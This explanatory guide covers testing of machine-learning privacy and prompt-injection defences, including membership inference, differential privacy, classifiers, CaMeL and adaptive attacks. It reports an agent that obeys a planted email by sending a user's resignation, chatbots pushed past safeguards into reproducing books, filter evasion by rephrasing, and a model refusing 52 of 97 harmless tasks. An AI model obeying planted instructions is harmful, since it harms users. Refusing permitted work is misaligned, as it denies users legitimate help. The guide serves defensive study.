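In membership inference, the attacker already has all or most of a person's record and learns whether the training data included it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls this the most general form of leakage. How much harm it does depends on what the people in the dataset have in common. Revealing that a man's record was in a clinic's data matters far more than revealing that his blog was in a large collection of web pages.

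Extraction recovers the training text or images themselves. For example, a model might complete the opening of a letter with the real address of the person who wrote it.

An attacker can also infer new information about a person. In attribute inference, as Sanderson and colleagues explain, the attacker combines part of someone's record with the model's output to fill in a missing part. Model inversion is a related attack that reconstructs what is typical of a class. If each class in a face-recognition model is one employee, the attack reconstructs that employee's face.

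A deployed system may also disclose data that it can access but was never trained on. The agency's assistant can open case files, so it can send one to the wrong person even if the model has memorised nothing. Prompt injection can cause this.

The provider is best placed to test for membership inference, extraction and inversion, because it has the training data. If the agency trains the model further on its own case files, it has to run those tests as well. Whether or not it does this further training, the agency is responsible for any disclosure of the case files through the assistant.

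### The test for membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets up the test as a game. The tester trains a model on some of the available records, then flips a coin to choose either one of those records or a new one from the same source. The attacker sees the chosen record, queries the model and guesses whether the model was trained on that record.

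The simplest attack uses only the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was among them. Against an image classifier, this attack was correct 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be training records. It was good at recognising pictures that the model had not trained on, but that does not expose anyone's data.

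An attack's average accuracy does not show whether it exposes some people with certainty. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1 per cent of people and guesses at random about the rest with one that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but among 100,000 people the first exposes 100 with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

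They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the simple attack found none of the members.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) accounts for the fact that some records are easier to classify than others. A clear photograph of a horse has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half with the record being tested and half without it. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the first group's confidence on that record and another to the second group's. Finally, the attacker queries the real model and checks which curve better fits its confidence.

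On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and on CIFAR-100 it found 27.6 per cent. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8 per cent, only about four points higher than the simple attack's. An auditor who saw only the two averages would hardly notice that LiRA identifies members the simple attack misses entirely.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false positives when members are rare. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients in a town of 100,000, and an attack performs as LiRA did on CIFAR-10. It would correctly identify 84 patients and wrongly identify 99 other people as patients, so fewer than half of the people it identified would be patients. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of members and non-members, almost 99 per cent of those it identified as members would be members.

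Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that this and other assumptions favouring the attacker have exaggerated the danger. They trained models with the usual techniques against overfitting (learning the quirks of particular examples), limited members to at most 10 per cent of the population, and did not let the attacker tune the attack on the target's own training data. Under these conditions, LiRA was much weaker and identified members less reliably. The records it identified as most vulnerable also changed a good deal when they retrained the model.

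Their conditions are suitable for estimating what an outsider could do. A provider that wants to know the worst case can reasonably give its testers more help than a real attacker would have. It should also train and test several versions of the model, since a record that seems safe in one may be exposed in another. Jebreel and Sánchez also offer a warning sign that takes less computation, the ratio of the model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. This ratio closely tracked LiRA's success.

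### How much the test reveals about language models

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference works on large language models, partly because many early tests were faulty. One well-known benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple program could separate the two groups by their words alone, without using the language model. High scores on the benchmark therefore mainly reflected changes in Wikipedia. The program found 94.7 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best attack on that benchmark.

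Wang and colleagues fixed this by testing a model partway through its training. They used text the model had already processed as members and text it had not yet reached as non-members. The developers had shuffled the training data beforehand, so the two groups did not differ in any other way. Attacks are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

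Those attacks used little computing power, however. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA against language models with up to a billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, the AUC was clearly above chance but stayed below 0.7. When one model was trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. This is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes a model on a small set of case files, because developers often train on such data several times.

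Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about a single document in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents into the training data, choosing by coin flip. The institute's published model was an almost perfect comparison because it had processed the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions.

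Even with that comparison, which no real attacker would have, their main attack caught only 3.8 per cent of documents that the model had processed once, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source of documents raised this to 31.4 per cent. Attacks without a comparison model did little better than chance. But the attack started to catch most papers when the model had processed them between four and eight times. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the training data included a whole collection.

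These results largely settle the dispute for small models. Training on a document once usually leaves a trace, but it is too faint to identify that document reliably. People whose details appear in many places are more exposed, and someone's 20 forum posts may be detectable as a group even when no single post is. The results are weaker evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Hayes and colleagues found that vulnerability grew with model size when the amount of training data stayed the same, but not when the data grew too.

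Researchers also disagree about whether a membership test can prove that a developer trained a model on a particular document. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites an argument by Zhang and colleagues that it cannot. If they are right, a person who suspects that a provider used her medical records would need other evidence, such as the provider's own list of sources.

### Recovering training text

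The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract much longer passages from four commercial products. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who recovered verbatim training data from ChatGPT in 2023.

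In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two produced the text on request. They used different settings for each product, so the figures can't be used to rank the four by safety. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. All four companies received a warning in September, but some of the systems still reproduced the text three months later.

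These were books, not personal records. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, whereas a private letter may appear once, so the percentages do not predict how often a chatbot would repeat somebody's address. They do show that a provider cannot rely on safeguards alone to stop a chatbot from repeating memorised text.

A provider also cannot use a membership test in place of an extraction test, because a model can reveal that a record was in its training data and still be very unlikely to output it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 of which were. They estimated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

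The 50-token test can be too strict for personal data, because an exact comparison would miss a leak in which the model gets a few words of a letter wrong but reproduces the telephone number correctly. A provider can test for such leaks with "canaries", invented records that it adds to the training data. Suppose it invents 1,000 telephone numbers for a fictitious client and includes one of them in the training data. If the model has memorised nothing, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it will assign the highest probability to that number. If the right number ranks first for several such clients, the model has almost certainly memorised them.

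### Inferring attributes

Attribute inference is harder to test for, because a correct guess does not always involve a leak. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age, postcode and medication, and can guess his diagnosis correctly 60 per cent of the time from those facts alone. A model trained only on other patients' records raises that to 70 per cent, and a model trained on his record too raises it to 90 per cent. Only the last 20 percentage points come from his own record. The other ten come from a general medical pattern that the model would have learned without it.

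A test should therefore compare the model with one trained without the person's record. If the tester compares it only with unaided guessing, ordinary medical knowledge will look like a leak. The ten points could still harm him, because an employer could use the general pattern to refuse him a job. Removing his record from the training data would not prevent this, so the remedy has to be a limit on who may use the model and for what.

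### Disclosure by a working system

The agency can test its assistant without shadow models. In a copy of the system with fictitious files, testers pose as each of 100 invented clients and ask for all 100 clients' files. The assistant should grant the 100 requests in which a client asks for their own file and refuse the other 9,900. A program can send all of these requests and repeat them in different wordings. This test would also catch disclosures that don't require a clever attack, such as a reply that mixes up two clients with the same surname.

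Testers also need to read the refusals. If a stranger asks about Ms Lee and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss her case, it has confirmed that she has one. That could be serious if the agency supports victims of violence. The effect is the same as in membership inference, but this leak is simple to fix. The assistant should give the same reply whether or not the person is a client.

### What differential privacy guarantees

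All these tests share the weakness of other attack tests, which is that someone may invent a better attack. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single record. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of models that the training might produce,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

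Here *e* is about 2.718, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *D* contain the man's record and *D′* leave it out, and let *S* be all the models that would lead a particular attacker to conclude that he was in the data. The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate, so

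true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ.

If δ is small enough to ignore and the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

When ε is 8, *e*^ε is about 2,981, and the formula gives a limit of 298 per cent. Such a model may still resist every known attack, but the evidence for its privacy would come from the attack tests, not the guarantee. Jebreel and Sánchez consider an ε of 1 or less meaningful.

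Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each step, the training program calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined result. The cap keeps any single record from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence it does have.

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that was trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many documents. The same document may also enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For three copies of a short document, the effective ε is 6 and the limit in the table rises from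 0.74 per cent to about 40 per cent, while for seven copies there is no useful limit.

A deployer should therefore ask which unit the privacy guarantee protects, as well as the value of ε. If the agency trains a model on its case files, the unit should be a client, because one client may have sent 30 messages. The VaultGemma Team also warn that applying differential privacy only to this later training leaves the original training data unprotected.

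Attack tests are still useful for catching programming mistakes. The VaultGemma Team ran the standard extraction test on about a million samples of training text and found no memorised text, although every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had repeated some. If the samples were random, the memorisation rate could still be up to three in a million. The full dataset of 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so up to 38,000 of them could be extractable without the test finding one.

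### What the guarantee costs

The noise that protects individuals also makes it harder for a model to learn facts. The VaultGemma Team compare their model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without this protection, and with GPT-2, which is several years older. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares how much of the same three models' writing is factually correct.

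| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy of text about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Factual accuracy of text about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The VaultGemma Team conclude that training with differential privacy now gives roughly the quality that ordinary training gave five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 also uses a newer training recipe. The loss is largest on trivia, as expected, because the training program treats a fact that appears in only one or two documents much like a private detail.

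A model this weak would probably write poor replies for the agency, and it would not stop the assistant from opening the wrong case file. Differential privacy suits a narrow task with plenty of data better, such as sorting messages by department. An organisation can also remove names or leave sensitive records out of the training data, which costs less but provides no comparable guarantee.

### When robustness training weakens privacy

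A defence against one kind of attack can make another easier. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal reported that image classifiers defended against adversarial inputs could be more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones. Membership inference depends on a difference between how a model treats pictures it has trained on and how it treats new ones. Adversarial training can widen that difference because it uses altered versions of each training picture as well as the original, which can strengthen that picture's influence on the model.

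Their results predate LiRA and rely on average accuracy, so they do not show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. They are still a good reason to measure both properties. A clinic that hardens a model for reading scans should repeat the membership test afterwards, and the ratio of losses that Jebreel and Sánchez suggest would give an early warning. The extra leakage would matter much less for a traffic sign classifier trained without personal data.

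### When the law treats a model as personal data

If a model can reveal people's data, the model may itself be subject to data protection law. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

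According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, those means include membership inference and inversion. Some models can never qualify, and Privacy-Web's *Hoe verhoudt de AVG zich tot AI-toepassingen* gives the example of a model that imitates a particular person's voice. National authorities assess other models case by case, using the developer's documents. These may cover how the developer limited personal data in training and how well the model resists current attacks.

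The EDPB does not say what rate is insignificant. One authority might accept an attack that identifies 0.3 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while another might object that this is 3,000 people in a dataset of a million. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* says authorities may diverge and advises developers to make sure they can produce evidence. The EDPB's work programme for 2024 and 2025 included further guidelines on anonymisation and on collecting data from the web for generative AI.

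The answer also affects organisations that buy models. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the deployer should have checked how the developer obtained the data, in as much detail as the risk warrants. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not make later use of the model unlawful. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would still apply to any personal data that the deployer collects while using the model, so an agency subject to it would still have duties towards the people in its case files. In Australia, *Privacy protection and security*, guidance for government agencies, likewise applies the national privacy principles to personal information that an AI system infers as well as to what people enter.

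Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures, including measures for the resilience of systems that process personal data, and regular testing of whether those measures work. It does not prescribe differential privacy or any particular attack test, and what is appropriate depends on the risk to the people concerned. PANELFIT points out that insiders as well as outsiders can exploit leakage from a trained model, and advises organisations to restrict access to both the model and the training data. If the agency trains a model on its case files, it should guard the model as carefully as the files, because an employee who copies the model to a laptop may be taking clients' personal data home.

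## Choosing defences and testing them again

Once tests have shown how an AI system fails, its provider can train the model to resist attacks, and the deployer can limit what a deceived model can do. Either can also filter inputs and outputs. *AgentSys* (2026), a study of defences for agents, sorts existing methods in much the same way. The agency in the invented example can't retrain a model it bought, but it decides which files its assistant can open.

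### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attacker's search part of the training. In the formula that Carlini and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the altered input *x′* that makes the model's loss *L* as large as possible within a limit ε. The developer then chooses the model's weights, θ, to make that worst case as small as possible on average:

minimise over θ the average of max *L*(*f*θ(*x′*), *y*), where the maximum covers every *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

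The training program takes a batch of pictures, alters them to fool the current model, and adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly. Because this changes the model, the program has to run a new attack for each batch. Each step of an attack needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so with ten attack steps per batch, training takes about 11 times as much computing.

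Developers can make adversarial training less strict by combining the loss on attacked pictures with the loss on ordinary ones. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a factor β that sets the weight on attacked pictures, from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for training only on attacked pictures.

The developer has to choose because making a model more resistant to attack usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. On those inputs, the ten most robust models in each category of Bunzel's comparison were 6 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. This is likely because some useful cues are faint. The texture of fur may help to distinguish a cat from a dog, but an attacker can reverse that cue with changes too small to see. Training for resistance therefore teaches the model to ignore the cue, which leaves it with less information even when nobody is attacking.

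Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A sign classifier trained on tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker greatly changes a few hundred pixels. *Generalist++* lists attempts to fix this by varying the type of limit on the changes during training, but treats robustness across several types of attack as a separate, unsolved trade-off. Unlike certified robustness, adversarial training provides no proof of robustness.

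With language models, there is no small limit ε to search within, so many developers have collected known attacks and trained on those. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a method closer to the original, in which OpenAI trained a language model to attack an agent that operates a web browser. The attacker drafts a malicious email or page, simulates the agent's response, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the draft. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who never see that reasoning.

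In one successful attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post explains the method but gives little evidence of how well it works, because it doesn't include success rates from before and after the training.

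Making a model more cautious may also make it less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test environment based on AgentDojo. They suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks and became more cautious. If so, it might refuse less often in a real office. A deployer can check how often the model refuses by running a few hundred of its own ordinary tasks.

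### Anthropic's filters

A filter is a separate program that checks what a user sends or what the model writes, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial training examples. One filter checked the user's input, and the other checked the output as the model produced it. When the list changes, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the filters.

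*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original pair of classifiers refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs. Each classifier also saw only half of the conversation, so the pair could miss a reply that looked innocent until it was read with the question.

They replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the question. This was more resistant but needed about 50 per cent more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to values the model has already calculated while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the exchange classifier.

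| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, as retested | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. If the older pair still added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model, the newest system would add less than 1 per cent. The refusal rate improved less than a fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent suggests, because it was only 0.073 per cent when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older pair. Two of the more expensive systems had lower refusal rates than the newest one.

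Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

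One success is too few to show that the final system is the most resistant. If it were no better than the older pair, the testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although one person's attempts usually resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

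Even an attack that gets past a filter may leave the attacker with a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test under two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older filters. Its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. But the size of the drop depended on the attack, so an attacker may yet find one that reduces the model's performance very little.

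### A filter on the agency's inbox

These filters look for a few dangerous subjects, but the agency needs one that recognises prompt injection. A planted request to send a file looks much like an ordinary office request. Suppose the agency buys a filter that catches 95 per cent of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Of the year's 50,000 messages, 200 are hostile and 49,800 are harmless.

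| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages (200) | 190 | 10 |
| Harmless messages (49,800) | 498 | 49,302 |

The filter correctly passes 99 per cent of harmless mail, but only 190 of its 688 alarms, or 28 per cent, are real. At five minutes per alarm, staff could review all of them in about 57 hours a year, which is manageable for the agency. A company with 50 million messages and the same proportions would have 498,000 false alarms. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that injection detectors need an extremely low false positive rate to be effective, and that many existing detectors do not achieve this.

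The agency could choose a stricter setting. If the filter then caught 99 per cent of hostile messages but flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones, it would miss two attacks instead of ten and raise 2,490 false alarms. Some harmless messages will be more likely to be flagged than others. For example, someone who has received a suspicious letter in the agency's name may copy it into a message to ask whether it is genuine, and the filter may well flag that message as an attack. The agency should therefore send flagged messages to a member of staff instead of deleting them automatically.

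The model may ignore some of the ten messages the filter missed. But the 95 per cent figure comes from a set of test messages, and an attacker can keep rewriting his. If each new version has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, he has a better than even chance of getting one past the filter in 14 attempts. His chances improve if he can see which messages were blocked. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

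### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A design limit works even when the model and the filter have both failed. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model. He advises designers to assume that whoever controls the text the model reads can use every tool it has.

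He recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's own. The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A client of the agency may see only her own file, so while the assistant handles her message, an ordinary program should fetch only the file that belongs to the account she logged in with. A stranger who plants an instruction to send him Ms Lee's file then gets nothing, however well he words it, because the assistant can't open her file on his behalf.

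The rule leaves some attacks open. If the violent former husband knows his victim's password, the program will treat him as the client. A letter he planted in her file months ago can still distort a reply to her. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer compare a new enquiry with similar cases, and a caseworker would have to do that instead.

The maker of a driverless car can't take away the model's permission to read signs, but it can design the car so that it doesn't act on a single reading alone. If the car's map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera doesn't detect one, the car can slow down anyway. This wouldn't help with a temporary sign that isn't on the map.

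People can also confirm consequential actions. OpenAI designed its browser agent to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and advises users to check each request carefully. OpenAI does not report how often people notice a bad request or how long the confirmations take. Confirmation probably helps less as people are asked more often. If staff spent 30 seconds approving each of the assistant's 50,000 replies, they would spend more than 400 hours a year on approvals, and most would soon approve without reading.

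The agency should require confirmation only for the few actions it can't undo. If clients request 600 changes of address a year and staff spend five minutes phoning each client on the old number, the calls take 50 hours a year and block an obvious way to divert somebody's post. The confirmation screen should show the actual recipient and file, taken directly from the program that will carry out the action, because a summary written by a manipulated model may be misleading.

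### Separating instructions from outside content

A more ambitious design is meant to keep outside text from influencing the system's plan at all. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison and uses two language models. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, a privileged model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model processes the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against the operator's rules.

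Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to find Ms Lee's latest letter and book the appointment she wants. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the letter, has the quarantined model extract a date from it, and enters the date in the calendar. If the letter also contains a hidden instruction to email her file to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't send email, and the program contains no step that does. The attacker can still make the quarantined model extract the wrong date. If the program has branches, the attacker may also influence which branch runs.

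*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a system confined to approved tools can still leak data through one of them. For example, if email is allowed, a planted instruction can make the system email data to an attacker. CaMeL can apply a narrower rule based on where data came from, such as refusing to send a file to any address found in an incoming letter. However, strong guarantees about where information flows remain difficult because CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python.

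CaMeL assumes a trusted person makes the request. In the agency's public inbox, the stranger's message is both the request and the untrusted text. The agency's staff would therefore have to write the programs in advance, one for each common type of enquiry, and let the model choose only the type. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong type, but this would only run a program he could have triggered with an honest enquiry.

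The protection makes agents much less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model must plan before it sees the data, so it performs poorly on tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains. It also needs an exact description of what each tool will return.

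Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately is not enough to protect the group. In one experiment with three agents, all using CaMeL, the first read a database of job applicants in which someone had planted an instruction. It returned the records to the second, which summarised them and passed the summary to the third to send to a colleague. The third treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents protected this way has the same weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

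Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model. The average success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of that improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without added protection, so the test could not show any benefit for it. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's design is better evidence for it than these results, because the design makes clear why a planted instruction can't add a step to the program.

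A product that uses only part of the design may not have that advantage. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two controls: Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL that checks an agent's commands without implementing the full system. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent lowered usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result in which Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

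*INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, so the results don't contradict each other, but they depend heavily on the details. For example, Progent relies on a language model to turn the user's task into rules, according to *AutoDojo* (2026). A buyer should ask who or what writes the product's rules.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences for *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the designers' own evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

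| Kind of defence | Defence tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text, or repeating the user's request after it | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on a collection of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on a collection of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
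| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the agent's actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew about it |

The rate was much lower on AgentDojo's standard attacks, which are fixed. It was as low as 1 per cent for the two methods in the top row and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign. The training-based defences used attacks prepared in advance, which *The Attacker Moves Second* compares with early failures in image recognition. In that field, training produced real resistance only when it included a continuing search for new attacks, and only to the kinds of attack covered by the search.

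If the agency's filter did no better than PIGuard, and all 200 hostile messages came from attackers this capable, at least 142 would get past it, and staff would still have 498 false alarms to review. That is a pessimistic case, since the researchers could see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt and had plenty of computing power. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their success rates also come from different tests, so PIGuard's lower figure doesn't prove that it is the best detector. Even so, they consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

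None of the 12 defences separates the plan from outside text as CaMeL does, so these results don't show how well such a design would resist attack.

A deployer should tell testers exactly which defence they face, because an attacker may find out, and MELON did worse when its testers knew. The testers should also have time to revise their attacks after seeing the results. The test report should give the attack success rate after an hour, a day and a week of effort, since a defence that lasts a week may be adequate for the agency even if it eventually fails.

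People as well as programs should test the filter. More than 500 people entered one contest, and between them they succeeded in every scenario in a set where an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The agency can't recruit 500 people, but it would learn more from two or three skilled testers who have read the filter's documentation than from another thousand old attacks.

The testers should also attack the configuration that the agency will use. *AutoDojo* developed its attacks with a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test, so it notes that its results understate what an attacker could achieve against the real configuration.

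### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection completely

Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is good enough. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers use them correctly, and he thinks no database would be safe if they worked only 99 per cent of the time.

In December 2025, David C and OpenAI both concluded that a complete remedy for prompt injection is unlikely. David C's reason is that the technology has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI focuses more on the attackers, comparing prompt injection to scams, which people keep reinventing, and says that it is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'". Neither argument is a proof, since David C assumes that models will keep working as they do now, and OpenAI assumes that agents will keep reading material that anyone can write.

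*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims that perfect prevention of prompt injection is mathematically impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space. The claim applies only where nothing enforces a separation between the two, so it does not apply to a system like CaMeL, which enforces the separation outside the model.

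*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it can't have all three of these properties: it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, and it makes every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a harm score and counts as safe below 0.5. The filter leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If such prompts get closer and closer to one that scores exactly 0.5, the filter must leave that one unchanged too, because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites. It therefore lets through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

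One borderline prompt hardly matters in practice, but under a stronger version of the theorem, a whole region of unsafe prompts survives if harm rises more steeply near the boundary than the filter can reduce it. This version also applies only to filters that rewrite prompts smoothly. The agency's filter blocks messages, so it can accept a score of 0.499 and reject one of 0.501, though it raises false alarms as a result. Bhatt and colleagues state that their results don't rule out blocking filters, better training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review.

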